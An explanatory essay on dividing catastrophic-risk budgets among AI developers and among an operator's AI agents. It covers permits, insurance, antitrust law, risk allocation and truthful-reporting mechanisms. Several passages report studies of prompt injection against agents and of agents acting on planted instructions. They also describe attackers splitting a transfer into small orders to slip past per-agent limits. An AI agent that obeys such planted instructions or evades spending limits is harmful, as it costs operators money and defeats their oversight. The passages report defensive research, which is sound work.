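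A charge of this kind doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $100 billion of damage, so one point of risk has an expected cost of $10 million a year. If the three AI developers had to pay that much per point, they would remove only 12.5 points and leave 77.5. Bringing the risk down to 30 points would take a charge of $48 million, which would equal the expected cost only if a catastrophe caused $480 billion of damage. If precautions then turned out to cost 50% more than the regulator expected, the same charge would leave 50 points of risk. Permits would keep the risk at 30 points, and their price would rise to $72 million. Permits are therefore safer if the purpose is to stay below a ceiling, while a charge makes sense when the regulator can estimate the harm but has no particular total in mind.

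### Compulsory insurance for AI developers

Ordinary insurers would struggle to cover extreme harm from AI because they have no past losses to base prices on, and one disaster could exceed any single insurer's capital. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) instead proposes catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a fund and receive yearly payments from the developer. If a defined disaster occurred, some or all of the investors' money would go towards the damage. Developers with worse scores on an independent safety index would pay more, and governments could require this cover for a licence.

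The proposal assumes investors would expect to lose 2% of the fund a year and demand a return of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, they could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. The article suggests the fund could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. But $5 billion is about 1% of the $480 billion catastrophe in the example, so the payments would reflect a small part of the harm. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expected the same problem with pandemics and recommended an explicit limit on liability, with the state or the public bearing losses above it.

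Pricing would also need estimates of disasters that have never happened. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for AI. The estimates would at least come from people who price losses for a living, although they would have no more experience of AI catastrophes than anyone else.

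Insurance has an advantage when risks interact, because an insurer that covers several parties has more reason than any one of them to pay for a precaution that also protects the others. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next to it. The owner ignores the neighbours' benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole street would count it. Similarly, if A reduces the risk from its interaction with B, its Shapley share falls by only half of the reduction, while a company that insured both would gain from all of it.

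### Permits for chips and robots

Two recent proposals do include tradable permits, but the permits ration inputs to AI. The better known proposal is *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Under its recommended course, Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. Countries limit growth to one doubling per year through tradable permits for computing power, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Robots also require permits. In 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots, and a permit for one costs about $200,000. Most of the permit fees go to American adults as a dividend, according to a passage quoted in Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*.

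These limits are partly about the balance of power. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American economy would grow about ninefold relative to China's within ten years. The permits do not distinguish between safe and dangerous uses. A chip used to answer customers' questions needs the same permit as one used to search for weaknesses in power grids, and trade will move chips to whoever can earn the most from them. Plan A therefore adds a separate ceiling on how capable AI may become.

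Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose allowances for the electricity that companies use to run AI models for customers. They want to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete, and they exclude the training of new models. Each company's free allocation depends on its own output:

allowances = computations × standard power per computation × adjustment factor

A company that doubles its computations therefore qualifies for twice as many allowances, so the total can grow with the industry unless the standard tightens enough to offset this. Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would use less computing than without the scheme, but their proof takes the price of an allowance as given. In their model, a company's use depends on that price and its running costs, while the number of allowances it receives affects only its finances. The theorem shows that a price discourages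 use, but it doesn't show that total use would stay under a cap.

| Proposal | What it counts | Limits the total? | Can the parties trade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk permits in the example | Risk | Yes | Yes |
| Gain-of-function charge or insurance | Expected damage | No | No |
| Catastrophe bonds | Risk, through a safety index | No | Only investors, who trade exposure to losses |
| Plan A | Chips and robots | Yes | Yes |
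| AI allowances | Electricity for running models | Only if the standard tightens | Yes |

None of the published proposals in the table both limits the total risk and lets developers trade shares of it, probably because inputs such as chips are much easier to count than risk. Plan A assumes that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten, and nobody could measure a developer's risk nearly as well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) proposes six rules for slowing a leading AI laboratory, all of which limit how it uses computing power, and lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each one. A regulator could combine the approaches by using risk estimates to set how much computing power each developer may use for each purpose, then letting developers trade these allowances only within the same purpose.

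### A market with only a few firms

Few companies develop the most capable AI, so one of them might be able to manipulate the price of permits. In the example, A is the only seller. If it held some permits back to raise the price, it would profit most by selling about 3.3 instead of 4, at $48.7 million each. This would raise the total cost of precautions by only about $1 million. C would still get about 3.7 permits, because the higher price would lead B to sell about a third of one.

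A more serious danger is that a company will buy permits to shut down a rival. Suppose a developer without permits has to stop operating, and the cost figures include the business it loses. If C bought all ten of A's permits, the two companies' combined costs would be $108 million higher than under the efficient trade. C could compensate A and still profit if A's customers were worth more than $108 million a year to C.

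A limit on holdings would prevent this. If no developer could hold more than 15 permits, C could still buy the four it needs in the example, but not all of A's. The regulator could also sell a reserve of permits each year, as the EPA did with sulphur dioxide allowances, so that newcomers would not depend on their rivals for permits.

Permits should probably also expire at the end of the year. Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save unused allowances, which is common in pollution markets. If risk permits could be saved, three developers that used 20 of their 30 points one year could create 40 points of risk the next, above the yearly ceiling. Expiry would also make hoarding permits expensive, although hoarding makes the public safer while the permits go unused.

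### Competition law

If developers set up a permit market themselves, they would be agreeing with their competitors on the total number of permits and how to divide them. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output or divide a market, whatever the reasons for them. Courts judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

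Felstead applies this law to four ways developers might pause together after one of their models fails a safety test. Companies that each decide to pause, without any agreement, face little legal risk. Companies that sign a contract to pause face considerable risk. If each company promises an independent auditor that it will pause when any company's model fails, the arrangement may still count as a joint restriction of output, though the companies would have a better argument that a court should weigh its benefits. Companies that pause because the law requires it do not violate competition law.

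On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under antitrust law for allegedly agreeing to slow the development of AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the executives' public statements and on press reports, not leaked documents. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow waiver from competition law, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both statements as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk. They do not object to companies slowing down individually (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*) or asking the government for regulation (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

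An antitrust exemption looks unlikely for now. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for one, but the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both safety rules and exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. The US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026 (DLA Piper, *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor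 collaboration guidelines*, 2026).

These objections apply to private agreements. If a government set the risk budget, issued the permits and required developers to hold them, the limits would be lawful on Felstead's analysis. Individual trades could still raise objections, since no law would require C to buy all of A's permits. Negotiations over permits could also give rivals an excuse to discuss their plans. An exchange that matched buyers and sellers anonymously would reduce that problem, but anonymity is hard to preserve with three participants.

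### Buying the right to endanger others

Many people will object that nobody should be able to buy the right to expose others to a catastrophe. One reply is that developers receive this right for free even without trade, and that trade changes only who creates the 30 points of risk the budget already allows.

This reply is correct about the total, but it doesn't justify giving A $192 million to give up a danger it had no right to impose. The regulator could sell the permits and give the money to the public, as Plan A does with its permit fees. At $48 million each, 30 permits would raise $1.44 billion a year. That is only about $5 per adult in the United States, and it would not satisfy someone who never agreed to the risk at any price.

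Trade also favours the developers that can pay most, who may not be those that do the most good. A company that uses AI to develop vaccines could lose permits to one that sells entertainment. The regulator can reserve some permits for work of public value, but it then faces the difficulty of comparing the benefits of different products again.

### Small savings and large errors

In the example, trading saves $48 million out of $1,488 million, or about 3%. If the developers spent that money on further precautions, they could remove one more point of risk. But the earlier error in the interaction between B and C changed the estimated joint risk by 12 points. A regulator with a limited staff would do better to improve its estimates than to run a market.

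The saving would be larger if the developers' costs differed more. If the q-th point cost A only $0.5q million, A would remove all 18 of its points and sell all ten permits, and trade would cut the total cost by 30%. If the original budget were divided proportionally, the cost before trade would already be about $1,444 million, so trade would save less than $4 million.

Tradable permits also give developers a continuing reason to become safer, which fixed shares do not. If a developer can sell a spare permit for $48 million, it has a reason to look for any precaution that would free up a permit and cost less than that. Over several years this incentive could matter more than the initial saving, as long as the regulator can recognise a real improvement.

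But trade can turn errors in the estimates into additional risk. Suppose the regulator has missed a harm pathway and C's true risk is twice its measured risk. When A sells four permits to C, A removes 4 real points and C adds 8. The calculated saving is still $48 million, but the public bears 4 more points of risk. Even if C doesn't know about the error, its precautions will look expensive because each one seems to remove only half as much risk as it really does. This makes C more likely to buy permits, so permits tend to go to developers whose risk the regulator has underestimated. For now, occasional trades that the regulator checks in advance seem more sensible than an open market in risk permits.

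## Dividing a budget among AI agents run by one operator

A company that runs many AI agents can set each agent's limit and change it at any time without the agent's consent, and no agent can leave for easier terms. Stability and compensation are therefore minor concerns here, though they matter a great deal between rival developers. The operator mainly wants to get as much useful work as possible from the risk it is willing or allowed to take.

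### An even split

Suppose an operator accepts a 1% chance per day that any of its 20 agents causes a serious failure, such as deleting a customer's data. If each agent takes 50 risky actions a day, an even split allows each action a failure chance of:

1% ÷ (20 × 50) = 0.001%, or one in 100,000

If the agents' individual chances of failure add up to at most 1%, the chance that at least one of them fails is also at most 1%, by the union bound. This holds even if the failures are related, provided each agent's chance is correct when all the agents are running.

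Such a low chance is hard to check. To be 95% confident that an action fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, the operator would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure, which would take all 20 agents 300 days. The operator also has to cap the number of actions, because the total risk still grows with each action.

An even split also wastes some of the risk budget. Looking up an address may use almost none of its one-in-100,000 share, while installing new software on a live system may be too risky to fit within the same share.

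### Moving unused allowance

Robotics researchers have studied this problem since at least 2008. In *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, Ono and Williams (2008) give the example of a racing driver who wants to finish quickly while limiting the chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall saves more time at a corner than on a straight, so the driver should take most of the permitted risk at the corners.

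Their method, iterative risk allocation, divides a total limit among the steps of a plan:

1. Give every step an equal share of the total.
2. Make the best plan that respects all the limits.
3. Find the steps where the limit holds the plan back, and those where the plan uses less risk than its limit allows.
4. Lower each unused limit part of the way towards the risk actually taken, and divide the freed allowance equally among the steps that were held back.
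5. Plan again, and stop when the result no longer improves.

The same steps work for agents. Suppose 15 of the 20 agents handle email and need only a 0.01% chance of failure per day, while five install software and use whatever they are allowed. An even split gives each agent 0.05%. If the operator takes back half of the unused allowance in each round, the limits change as follows:

| Round | Each of 15 email agents | Each of 5 software agents | Total |
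|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.11% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.14% | 1% |
| After many rounds | 0.01% | 0.17% | 1% |

The software agents end up with more than three times their original allowance, and the email agents lose only allowance they weren't using. Since no limit falls below the risk already being taken, the previous plan is always still permitted, so each round is at least as good as the one before. But the method may miss the best division, because it shares the freed allowance equally among the software agents even if one could do far more with it than the others.

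Ono and Williams tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that maps the floor of Monterey Bay, California. The vehicle collects better data when it travels lower, but currents may push it into the seafloor. The limit was a 5% chance of a crash over 20 steps of five seconds each.

| Planning method | Average height above seafloor | Chance of a crash | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method with evenly spread risk | 99.3 m | below 0.001% | 1.9 s |
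| Iterative risk allocation | 55.2 m | 3.7% | 4.1 s |
| Random sampling | 51.1 m | 8.5% | 481 s |

The older method left almost all of the permitted risk unused, while the sampling method exceeded the limit and took longer to plan the trip than the vehicle would take to make it. Reallocation accounts for only part of the gain over the older method, because that method also used a much more cautious formula for the total risk. Engineers still use the approach. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026), for example, divides a joint limit among separate constraints in the same way.

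### Setting a price for risk

The operator can find out where extra allowance is most useful by announcing a price for risk and letting each agent work out how much it would use at that price. The operator then raises the price if the total is above the budget and lowers it if the total is below. Economists call this process tâtonnement, French for "groping".

Suppose a software agent and an email agent share a risk budget of a 0.10% daily chance of failure, or ten hundredths of a percent. The first hundredth is worth about $60 of work to the software agent and $30 to the email agent, and each further hundredth an agent uses is worth $5 less than its last.

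| Price per hundredth | Software agent uses | Email agent uses | Total | Operator's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10 | 4 | 14 | Raise the price |
| $30 | 6 | 0 | 6 | Lower the price |
| $20 | 8 | 2 | 10 | Stop |

This division produces work worth $370 a day, compared with $325 for an even split. No money changes hands, unlike in the permit trades between developers. The price is only a number in the calculation, so nobody has to decide which agent deserves to be paid.

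Ono and Williams (2009), in *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement*, proved that this process finds the best division if each additional bit of risk is worth no more than the last. They tested it on a simulated water tanker and reconnaissance aircraft fighting a forest fire, with a 0.1% limit on the chance of losing either one. Flying low helped the tanker drop its water and the reconnaissance aircraft take better measurements, but the researchers made flying low 100 times as valuable for the tanker. The tanker received 99.2% of the permitted risk and used nearly all of it directly above the fire. The two aircraft's combined score was within 0.01% of what a central planner achieved.

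The price method was also faster, taking 37.5 seconds on average with eight agents, compared with 318.5 for the central planner. That speed depended on an efficient search for the price, since adjusting it in proportion to the excess demand took 797.8 seconds. Ono and Williams (2009), in *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems*, note that these times exclude communication delays. They also assume that one agent's choices do not restrict another's, which is often false for AI agents working on the same files.

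*Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025) drops that assumption. Its planner chose routes for teams of five or ten simulated robots that had to avoid one another and dangerous areas. When the risk budget was split evenly and the shares were fixed, the planner solved none of the test problems at any budget, because some robot always needed more than its share. Once the planner could move risk allowance between robots, the starting split hardly mattered.

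One study compared two ways of moving risk allowance between robots. A simple transfer from robots with spare allowance to those without enough found valid routes about three-quarters of the time under the tightest budgets. A price-based method succeeded more often and found shorter routes when the budget was looser. The study's "risk" is a learned score for how close the robots come to obstacles, added up along their routes, and does not directly measure the chance of a crash.

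### Charging each action to a shared account

The underwater vehicle's planner used a model of how strongly currents were likely to push the vehicle. Nobody has a comparable model of the mistakes an AI agent may make when it reads email or writes code. Recent methods for such agents therefore estimate the harm from each action just before it happens and count that estimate against a shared budget.

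Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, divide a risk budget among the successive steps of a single agent's task. Before each step, their system generates several possible outcomes and scores the danger of each, using fixed rules and an AI grader. It then compares a weighted average of the worst scores with the remaining budget, so a dangerous early step leaves less of the budget for later ones. If the average is too high, the system rejects the step and tries another. After about three failed attempts, it ends the task with a safe default response.

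The researchers tested the system against attackers who planted instructions in the agent's input. Across four older models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 77% to 45%. With only the budget removed, attacks succeeded about 86% of the time, and removing any other component weakened the defense less. This shows that the system needs some limit, but not that a shared limit works better than a separate one for each step. The budget is a score of about 20 on the system's own scale, which an operator can't convert into a probability of failure, such as 1%.

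Mohammadi and Bindschaedler come closer to dividing a budget among many agents in *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026). They simulated 50 agents that buy supplies for one company. Each agent may spend up to $50,000 per order, and the company will accept $250,000 in losses it can't recover. A sudden price rise gives every agent a reason to buy at once.

When the agents had only individual limits, every order was permitted, but losses exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that limit. With a thousand agents, losses averaged 48 times the limit. Shutting down the agents after losses reached the limit worked well only if the operator saw the losses immediately. When the delay was as long as the buying rush, losses reached 2.2 times the limit.

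A shared account kept the losses within the limit in every run. Before each order, a program outside the agent's control charged the account 52% of the order's value, an amount the actual loss would exceed only 5% of the time. The program refused the order if the account did not have enough left. An even split of the $250,000 would have given each agent $5,000, too little to cover the $7,800 charge for a typical $15,000 order.

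The shared account did reduce how much work got done. It allowed only 14% of the orders in the rush, and once agents had used up the budget, routine orders had to wait until the account was refilled. An operator could keep part of the budget for routine work, but would then have to refuse even more orders in a rush.

### When the agents are copies of one model

The purchasing agents failed together because they reacted to the same event. Copies of one model can also fail together because they share the same flaws. In the tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues described earlier, when at least one of two copies failed, both usually did.

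Suppose each of 20 agents has a 0.05% chance of failing on a given day. The table compares independent failures with two cases in which a shared flaw, when triggered, makes every agent fail at once:

| Cause of failures | At least one agent fails | All 20 fail | Expected failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely separate | 1.0% | practically zero | 0.01 |
| Half separate, half shared | 0.52% | 0.025% | 0.01 |
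| Entirely shared | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.01 |

If the budget limits only the chance that at least one agent fails, copies look safer than independent agents. An operator that knew its 20 agents would always fail together could raise each agent's allowance from 0.05% to 1% and stay within a 1% total. It would then have a 1% chance each day of losing all 20 agents at once, and the expected number of failures would be 20 times as high.

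Limiting expected failures would prevent this increase, but the three rows of the table would still count as equal. If 20 simultaneous failures are much worse than 20 failures on different days, perhaps because staff can repair only a few systems at a time, the operator needs a separate limit on how many agents may fail at once.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler looked for shared causes in the records of an existing security test, where agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of the agents that encountered an instruction took the same outside action, such as sending a message, and the figure was never below 48%. The records show that giving agents different tasks is weak protection against a shared attack, but they do not isolate the effect of using one model.

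Shared causes can also make the charges too low. In one version of the purchasing simulation, the price rise cut the average amount the company could recover on an order from 75% of its value to 25%. The shared account then exceeded its real limit in 59% of runs, while its records showed no problem. Raising the charges as soon as the rush began solved this, but raising them a tenth of the way through the rush still left 39% of runs over the limit. Capping in advance how many agents can act on the same news or instruction therefore seems safer than relying on detecting a rush.

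### The Quantified Risk Budgeting project

Delegation Risk Framework's *Quantified Risk Budgeting* is a web project that proposes passing a budget down through the levels of an AI system, using methods from finance, engineering and economics. Ozzie Gooen wrote most of it over a few days with substantial help from Claude, according to the site's *About This Site* page. The page warns that some numbers and citations may be wrong. For example, the project credits the limit of one failure per billion flight-hours to nuclear safety, although it comes from aviation. The page also warns that nobody has tested the recommendations in working systems, so they are best read as proposals.

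The main example, in Delegation Risk Framework's *Euler Allocation*, starts with a board that accepts $10 million of expected harm a year. The engineering division receives $4 million, of which $2 million goes to writing code. That amount is divided again:

| Component | Yearly budget |
|---|---|
| AI that writes the code | $800,000 |
| Coordinator | $500,000 |
| AI that checks the code | $400,000 |
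| Human approval | $300,000 |

Nested limits, which banks and other large organisations use, also suit AI agents well because an operator can enforce them however it chose the amounts. The amounts here are only illustrative. The code-writing AI gets the most because it could have the most impact, but the $800,000 isn't based on any measured risk.

Euler allocation is less useful here. If the budget measures expected harm and the operator assigns each loss to one component, the shares add up to the total without it. For other measures, Euler shares often don't add up to the total, and by the project's own account, a suitable measure for AI is still missing.

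The project also borrows fault trees, but multiplying the failure chances of two safeguards is correct only if they are independent. ISO 26262, a car safety standard that the project cites, includes a check for independence in its rules for dividing safety requirements. An operator should adopt that check along with the arithmetic, and two copies of one model would probably not pass it.

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Quick Reference* measures dependence with the ratio of actual to independent risk described earlier, which it calls an "entanglement tax". For the 20 agents whose failures are entirely shared, this ratio is 0.05 if the operator counts days with any failure, which looks like a large improvement. If the operator counts days on which all 20 fail, the ratio is extremely high. A single ratio could therefore mislead an operator who doesn't know which event it measures.

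### Delegating to sub-agents

Agents can also start other agents to do part of a task. If an agent with a daily allowance of 0.05% starts ten sub-agents and each automatically receives the same allowance, the eleven agents together have 0.55%. The total stays fixed only if each sub-agent's allowance comes out of its parent's.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose separate accounts for each agent, its project and the company. The charge for an action has to fit within all three. The system sets aside the charge before the action starts, so that two agents can't spend the same allowance, and returns it if the action is cancelled. Agents could also pass allowance to one another as tokens that they use up by acting. The simulation did not include these tokens, so it is unknown whether they would control long chains of delegation.

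It did test the accounts for separate projects. When one project's agents went out of control and competed for the whole company's budget, another project completed only 48% of its work. Limiting each project to 60% of the company's budget raised that share to 89%, and the company still stayed within its overall limit.

Charging by expected loss also makes it harder to evade limits by splitting a task into small pieces. In the simulation, an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into orders that each passed the individual limits. Those limits alone let the whole amount through, while the shared account allowed $459,000. Adding a cap of 5% of the budget per agent reduced this to $200,000, even with 40 agents working together. These results depend on correct charges. When the attackers could label final payments as refundable, about $1 million got through.

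A coordinating agent also has to choose which sub-agents to use. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) gives a method for tasks that several sequences of agents could complete. It divides the permitted chance of failure into small equal pieces. At each stage, it records the safest sequence for each number of pieces used so far, then extends those sequences to the next stage, so it doesn't have to examine every combination. For example, with two agents and a 1% limit divided into ten pieces, it would compare every split, such as 0.1% for the first agent and 0.9% for the second.

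They prove that, with enough data, the result is close to the best possible if the agents' losses are independent. They also report that the method tolerates a reasonable amount of correlation in tests with simulated control tasks. They justify assuming independence by arguing that whether an agent behaves safely is often separate from whether it completes its task. This is plausible for a drone that flies through one room after another, but less so for a sub-agent that carries out a harmful instruction from its parent.

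### Finding which agent caused a failure

After a failure, the operator may want to reduce the allowance of the agent responsible. It has an advantage over a regulator of rival companies because it can rerun the task without one of the agents.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes such reruns for a team in which one agent plans an analysis, another searches a database and a third interprets the results. To see how the team does without the database agent, the operator replays the record up to that agent's first message, substitutes an inactive or standard agent, and lets the other two continue. Repeating this for every group of agents gives the scores needed to calculate each agent's Shapley value.

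They use this method only for successful tasks. When a task fails, they look for the first error, penalise the harmful step and reward later attempts to repair it. If the planner asks for data from the wrong year and the analyst tries to correct this, the planner gets the blame even if the correction fails. This avoids punishing agents for trying to help, but it could spare a checking agent that failed at its only job, catching the planner's mistake.

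The proposal is meant for training agents and includes no experiments. Tang and colleagues measured something similar in the simulations described earlier, where a few agents accounted for most of the risk. But their accuracy figures show how closely a quick estimate matched the full Shapley calculation, and even a perfect match would not prove that the right agent was blamed.

Even when the operator blames the right agent for a failure, that one failure is a poor basis for setting allowances. An agent that takes 900 of the fleet's 1,000 daily actions will probably cause most of the failures even if it is the most careful, so the operator should compare failures per action and account for how dangerous the actions are. If the cause is a flaw in a model that all 20 agents share, reducing one agent's allowance leaves the other 19 with the same flaw and their full allowances. The operator would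 do better to count the failure against the model and restrict every copy until the flaw is fixed.

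## Choosing rules that do not reward misreported risk

An operator can rerun its own agents to find out how risky they are, but a regulator of rival companies has to rely partly on what the companies report. A company may gain by misreporting its risk. Economists call a rule incentive compatible if each party does best by reporting truthfully.

### Which way a developer would lie

Whether a developer gains by overstating or understating its risk depends on how the regulator uses the reported figure. If the regulator lets a developer operate only when its reported risk is at most 10 points, a developer that creates 15 has a reason to report 9, while one that creates 5 has no reason to lie. A fee for each reported point gives every developer a reason to report less.

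If reported risk is a claim on the budget, the incentive is reversed. The table shows what A receives from the 30-point budget if it exaggerates its true claim of 18 points while B and C honestly claim 34 and 38:

| Rule | A claims 18 | A claims 36 | A claims 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 6 | 10 | 17.4 |
| Equal awards | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Equal losses | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Talmud | 9 | 10 | 10 |

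Under the equal losses rule, A can get the whole budget by exaggerating its claim enough. Under the proportional rule, if all three developers double their claims, their shares are the same as if they had all been honest. But if only B and C double theirs, A's share falls from 6 points to 3.3, so even a developer that would prefer to be honest has a reason to exaggerate too.

A developer can also exaggerate its risk at first and lower its estimate later. After claiming 36 points to get a larger share, A could withdraw the exaggeration and present the change as an 18-point improvement without having made anything safer.

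### The uniform rule

A gains nothing by exaggerating under the equal awards rule, which is a special case of the uniform rule. *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences* (Sprumont, 1991) considers a group that divides a fixed amount, where each member has an ideal share. When the ideal shares add up to more than the total, the uniform rule puts the same cap on every share, just as the equal awards rule does. When they add up to less, the uniform rule sets a common minimum instead.

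Suppose A wants only 4 of the 30 points. The cap is then 13, so A receives 4 and B and C receive 13 each. A can't gain by lying because it has what it wants. B can't gain either, because it receives 13 points for any claim of 13 or more and less for a smaller claim.

Sprumont proved that the uniform rule is the only one with all three of these properties: nobody ever gains by misreporting, whatever the others report; nobody receives more than they want while others go short; and the result does not depend on the parties' names. Fixed equal shares would give A 10 points even when it wants only 4. Proportional shares reward exaggeration. Serving the developers in a fixed order, with each taking all it wants, would give A 18 points, B 12 and C none, so the result would depend on the order.

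The theorem assumes single-peaked preferences, meaning each party has one ideal share and likes a share less the further it is above or below that ideal. Such results are rare without some restriction on preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a vote has more than two possible outcomes, the only voting method that never rewards a false ballot is one in which a single voter decides. Sprumont also assumes that each party cares only about its own share and that nobody makes payments.

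These assumptions don't fully hold for a risk budget. B may care about A's share, because B's agents can be more active if A's tool is less active. If developers can sell their points, each one's ideal share is the whole budget, so the rule gives everyone 10 points regardless of need. A developer can still gain by splitting into several companies.

The more serious limitation is that the rule gives developers a reason to report truthfully how much risk they want to create, but not how much they actually create. If B receives 10 points but creates 15, it still gains by reporting 10.

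### Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments

Equal shares also don't account for differences in cost. In the trading example, if each developer had 10 points, the last point removed would cost developer A $32 million and developer C $56 million. A regulator that wants to give points to the developers that value them most has to ask each developer how much it values them, and has to use payments to make honest answers worthwhile.

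The best-known method is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. The regulator chooses the division with the highest total reported value, then charges each party for the loss its participation causes the others.

Suppose the regulator divides the 30 points into three permits of 10 points each, and the developers value them as follows:

| Developer | First permit ($ million) | Second permit ($ million) | Permits received | Payment ($ million) | Net gain ($ million) |
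|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 90 | 60 | 2 | 80 | 70 |
| C | 80 | 30 | 1 | 50 | 30 |

The three highest values are 90, 80 and 60, so B receives two permits and C one. Without B, C would have received two permits and A one, worth 80 + 30 + 50 = $160 million to them. With B present, A and C get only $80 million, so B pays the $80 million difference. C pays $50 million because A would otherwise have received C's permit, which is worth that much to A.

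If C pretended that a second permit was worth $70 million, it would win two permits but pay $110 million, exactly what they are worth to it, and so gain nothing. If B hid the value of its second permit, it would receive one permit for $30 million and gain $60 million instead of $70 million. A developer's report affects how many permits it gets, but the price of any given number of permits depends only on the other developers' reports.

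This protection doesn't cover collusion. If A reports that permits are worth nothing to it, B and C receive the same permits as before, but B pays $30 million instead of $80 million and C pays nothing. B and C could each give A $10 million for misreporting, and all three would be better off. The regulator's revenue would fall from $130 million to $30 million.

### Why the payments may not balance

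A regulator that sells permits can keep the revenue. The payments are harder to arrange when developers share the cost of something, because they may not cover it. (The budget that fails to balance here is one of money, not risk.)

*Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs* (Moulin and Shenker, 1996) gives an example with two users of a network, who could equally be two developers sharing a monitoring service. The service costs $6 million for one developer or $8 million for both, and is worth $5 million to each. Both should have it, since their combined benefit of $10 million exceeds the $8 million cost. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method, each pays the part of the cost that the other's benefit does not cover, which is 8 − 5 = $3 million. Together they pay $6 million, leaving a $2 million deficit.

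The deficit grows if the two developers help each other. When one developer says the service is worth $7 million, its own charge stays at $3 million but the other's falls to $2 million. If both say this, each pays $2 million and somebody else has to cover half the cost.

No other formula avoids the problem entirely. Moulin and Shenker credit Jerry Green, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-Jacques Laffont with proving in 1976 that a cost-sharing rule can't always be truthful, efficient (producing the greatest total benefit) and balanced at the same time. If the developers had to make up the deficit themselves, their charges would again depend on their own reports, and they would have a reason to misreport.

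A rule can balance the budget if it gives up efficiency. The regulator offers each developer the service for its Shapley share of the cost, here $4 million. If anyone declines, the regulator recalculates the shares for those that remain and asks again. If both developers truly value the service at $5 million, both accept and together pay the full $8 million. But suppose the service is worth $3.9 million to one developer and $5.9 million to the other. The first declines to pay $4 million, and the second then declines to pay $6 million alone. Neither gets the service, even though its combined value to them is $1.8 million more than the cost of serving both.

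In this example, the worst possible loss from such refusals is $2 million, while the worst possible deficit under the efficient method is $4 million. With more than three users, either figure can be the larger one. Moulin and Shenker prefer the balanced rules, partly because groups can't gain by lying together. They prove that, among balanced rules of this kind, the one based on the Shapley value has the smallest worst-case loss of benefit.

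However, their results hold only if no party adds more to a larger group than to a smaller one, the same condition that keeps the Shapley value in the core. The original three-developer example does not meet this condition. A's Shapley share is 10 points when it operates alone, 16 with B and 18 with both B and C. A might decline a share of 18 and then want to return after C left. Moulin and Shenker left the study of costs that compound in this way to future work.

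### Asking developers what safety costs

In 1977 Evan Kwerel proposed a way to get honest reports from polluters using permits and a subsidy. Each firm knows its own cost of cutting pollution. The regulator doesn't know those costs, but it can measure each firm's pollution and knows how much harm the total does. According to Montero (2006), in *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons*, the regulator asks firms for their costs, issues a number of permits based on the answers, and promises to buy back unused permits at a fixed price. It chooses both numbers so that:

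buy-back price = reported cost of removing one more unit = harm done by one more unit

To apply this to the trading example, suppose that one more point of risk does harm worth $1.6 million multiplied by the number of points already permitted. At 30 points, the harm is $48 million, which is also the true cost of removing another point. The regulator should therefore issue 30 permits. If the developers misreport their costs, the result is:

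| Reported costs | Permits issued | Buy-back price ($ million) | Market price ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% too high | 38.6 | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| True | 30 | 48 | 48 |
| Half the true costs | 18 | 28.8 | 57.6 |

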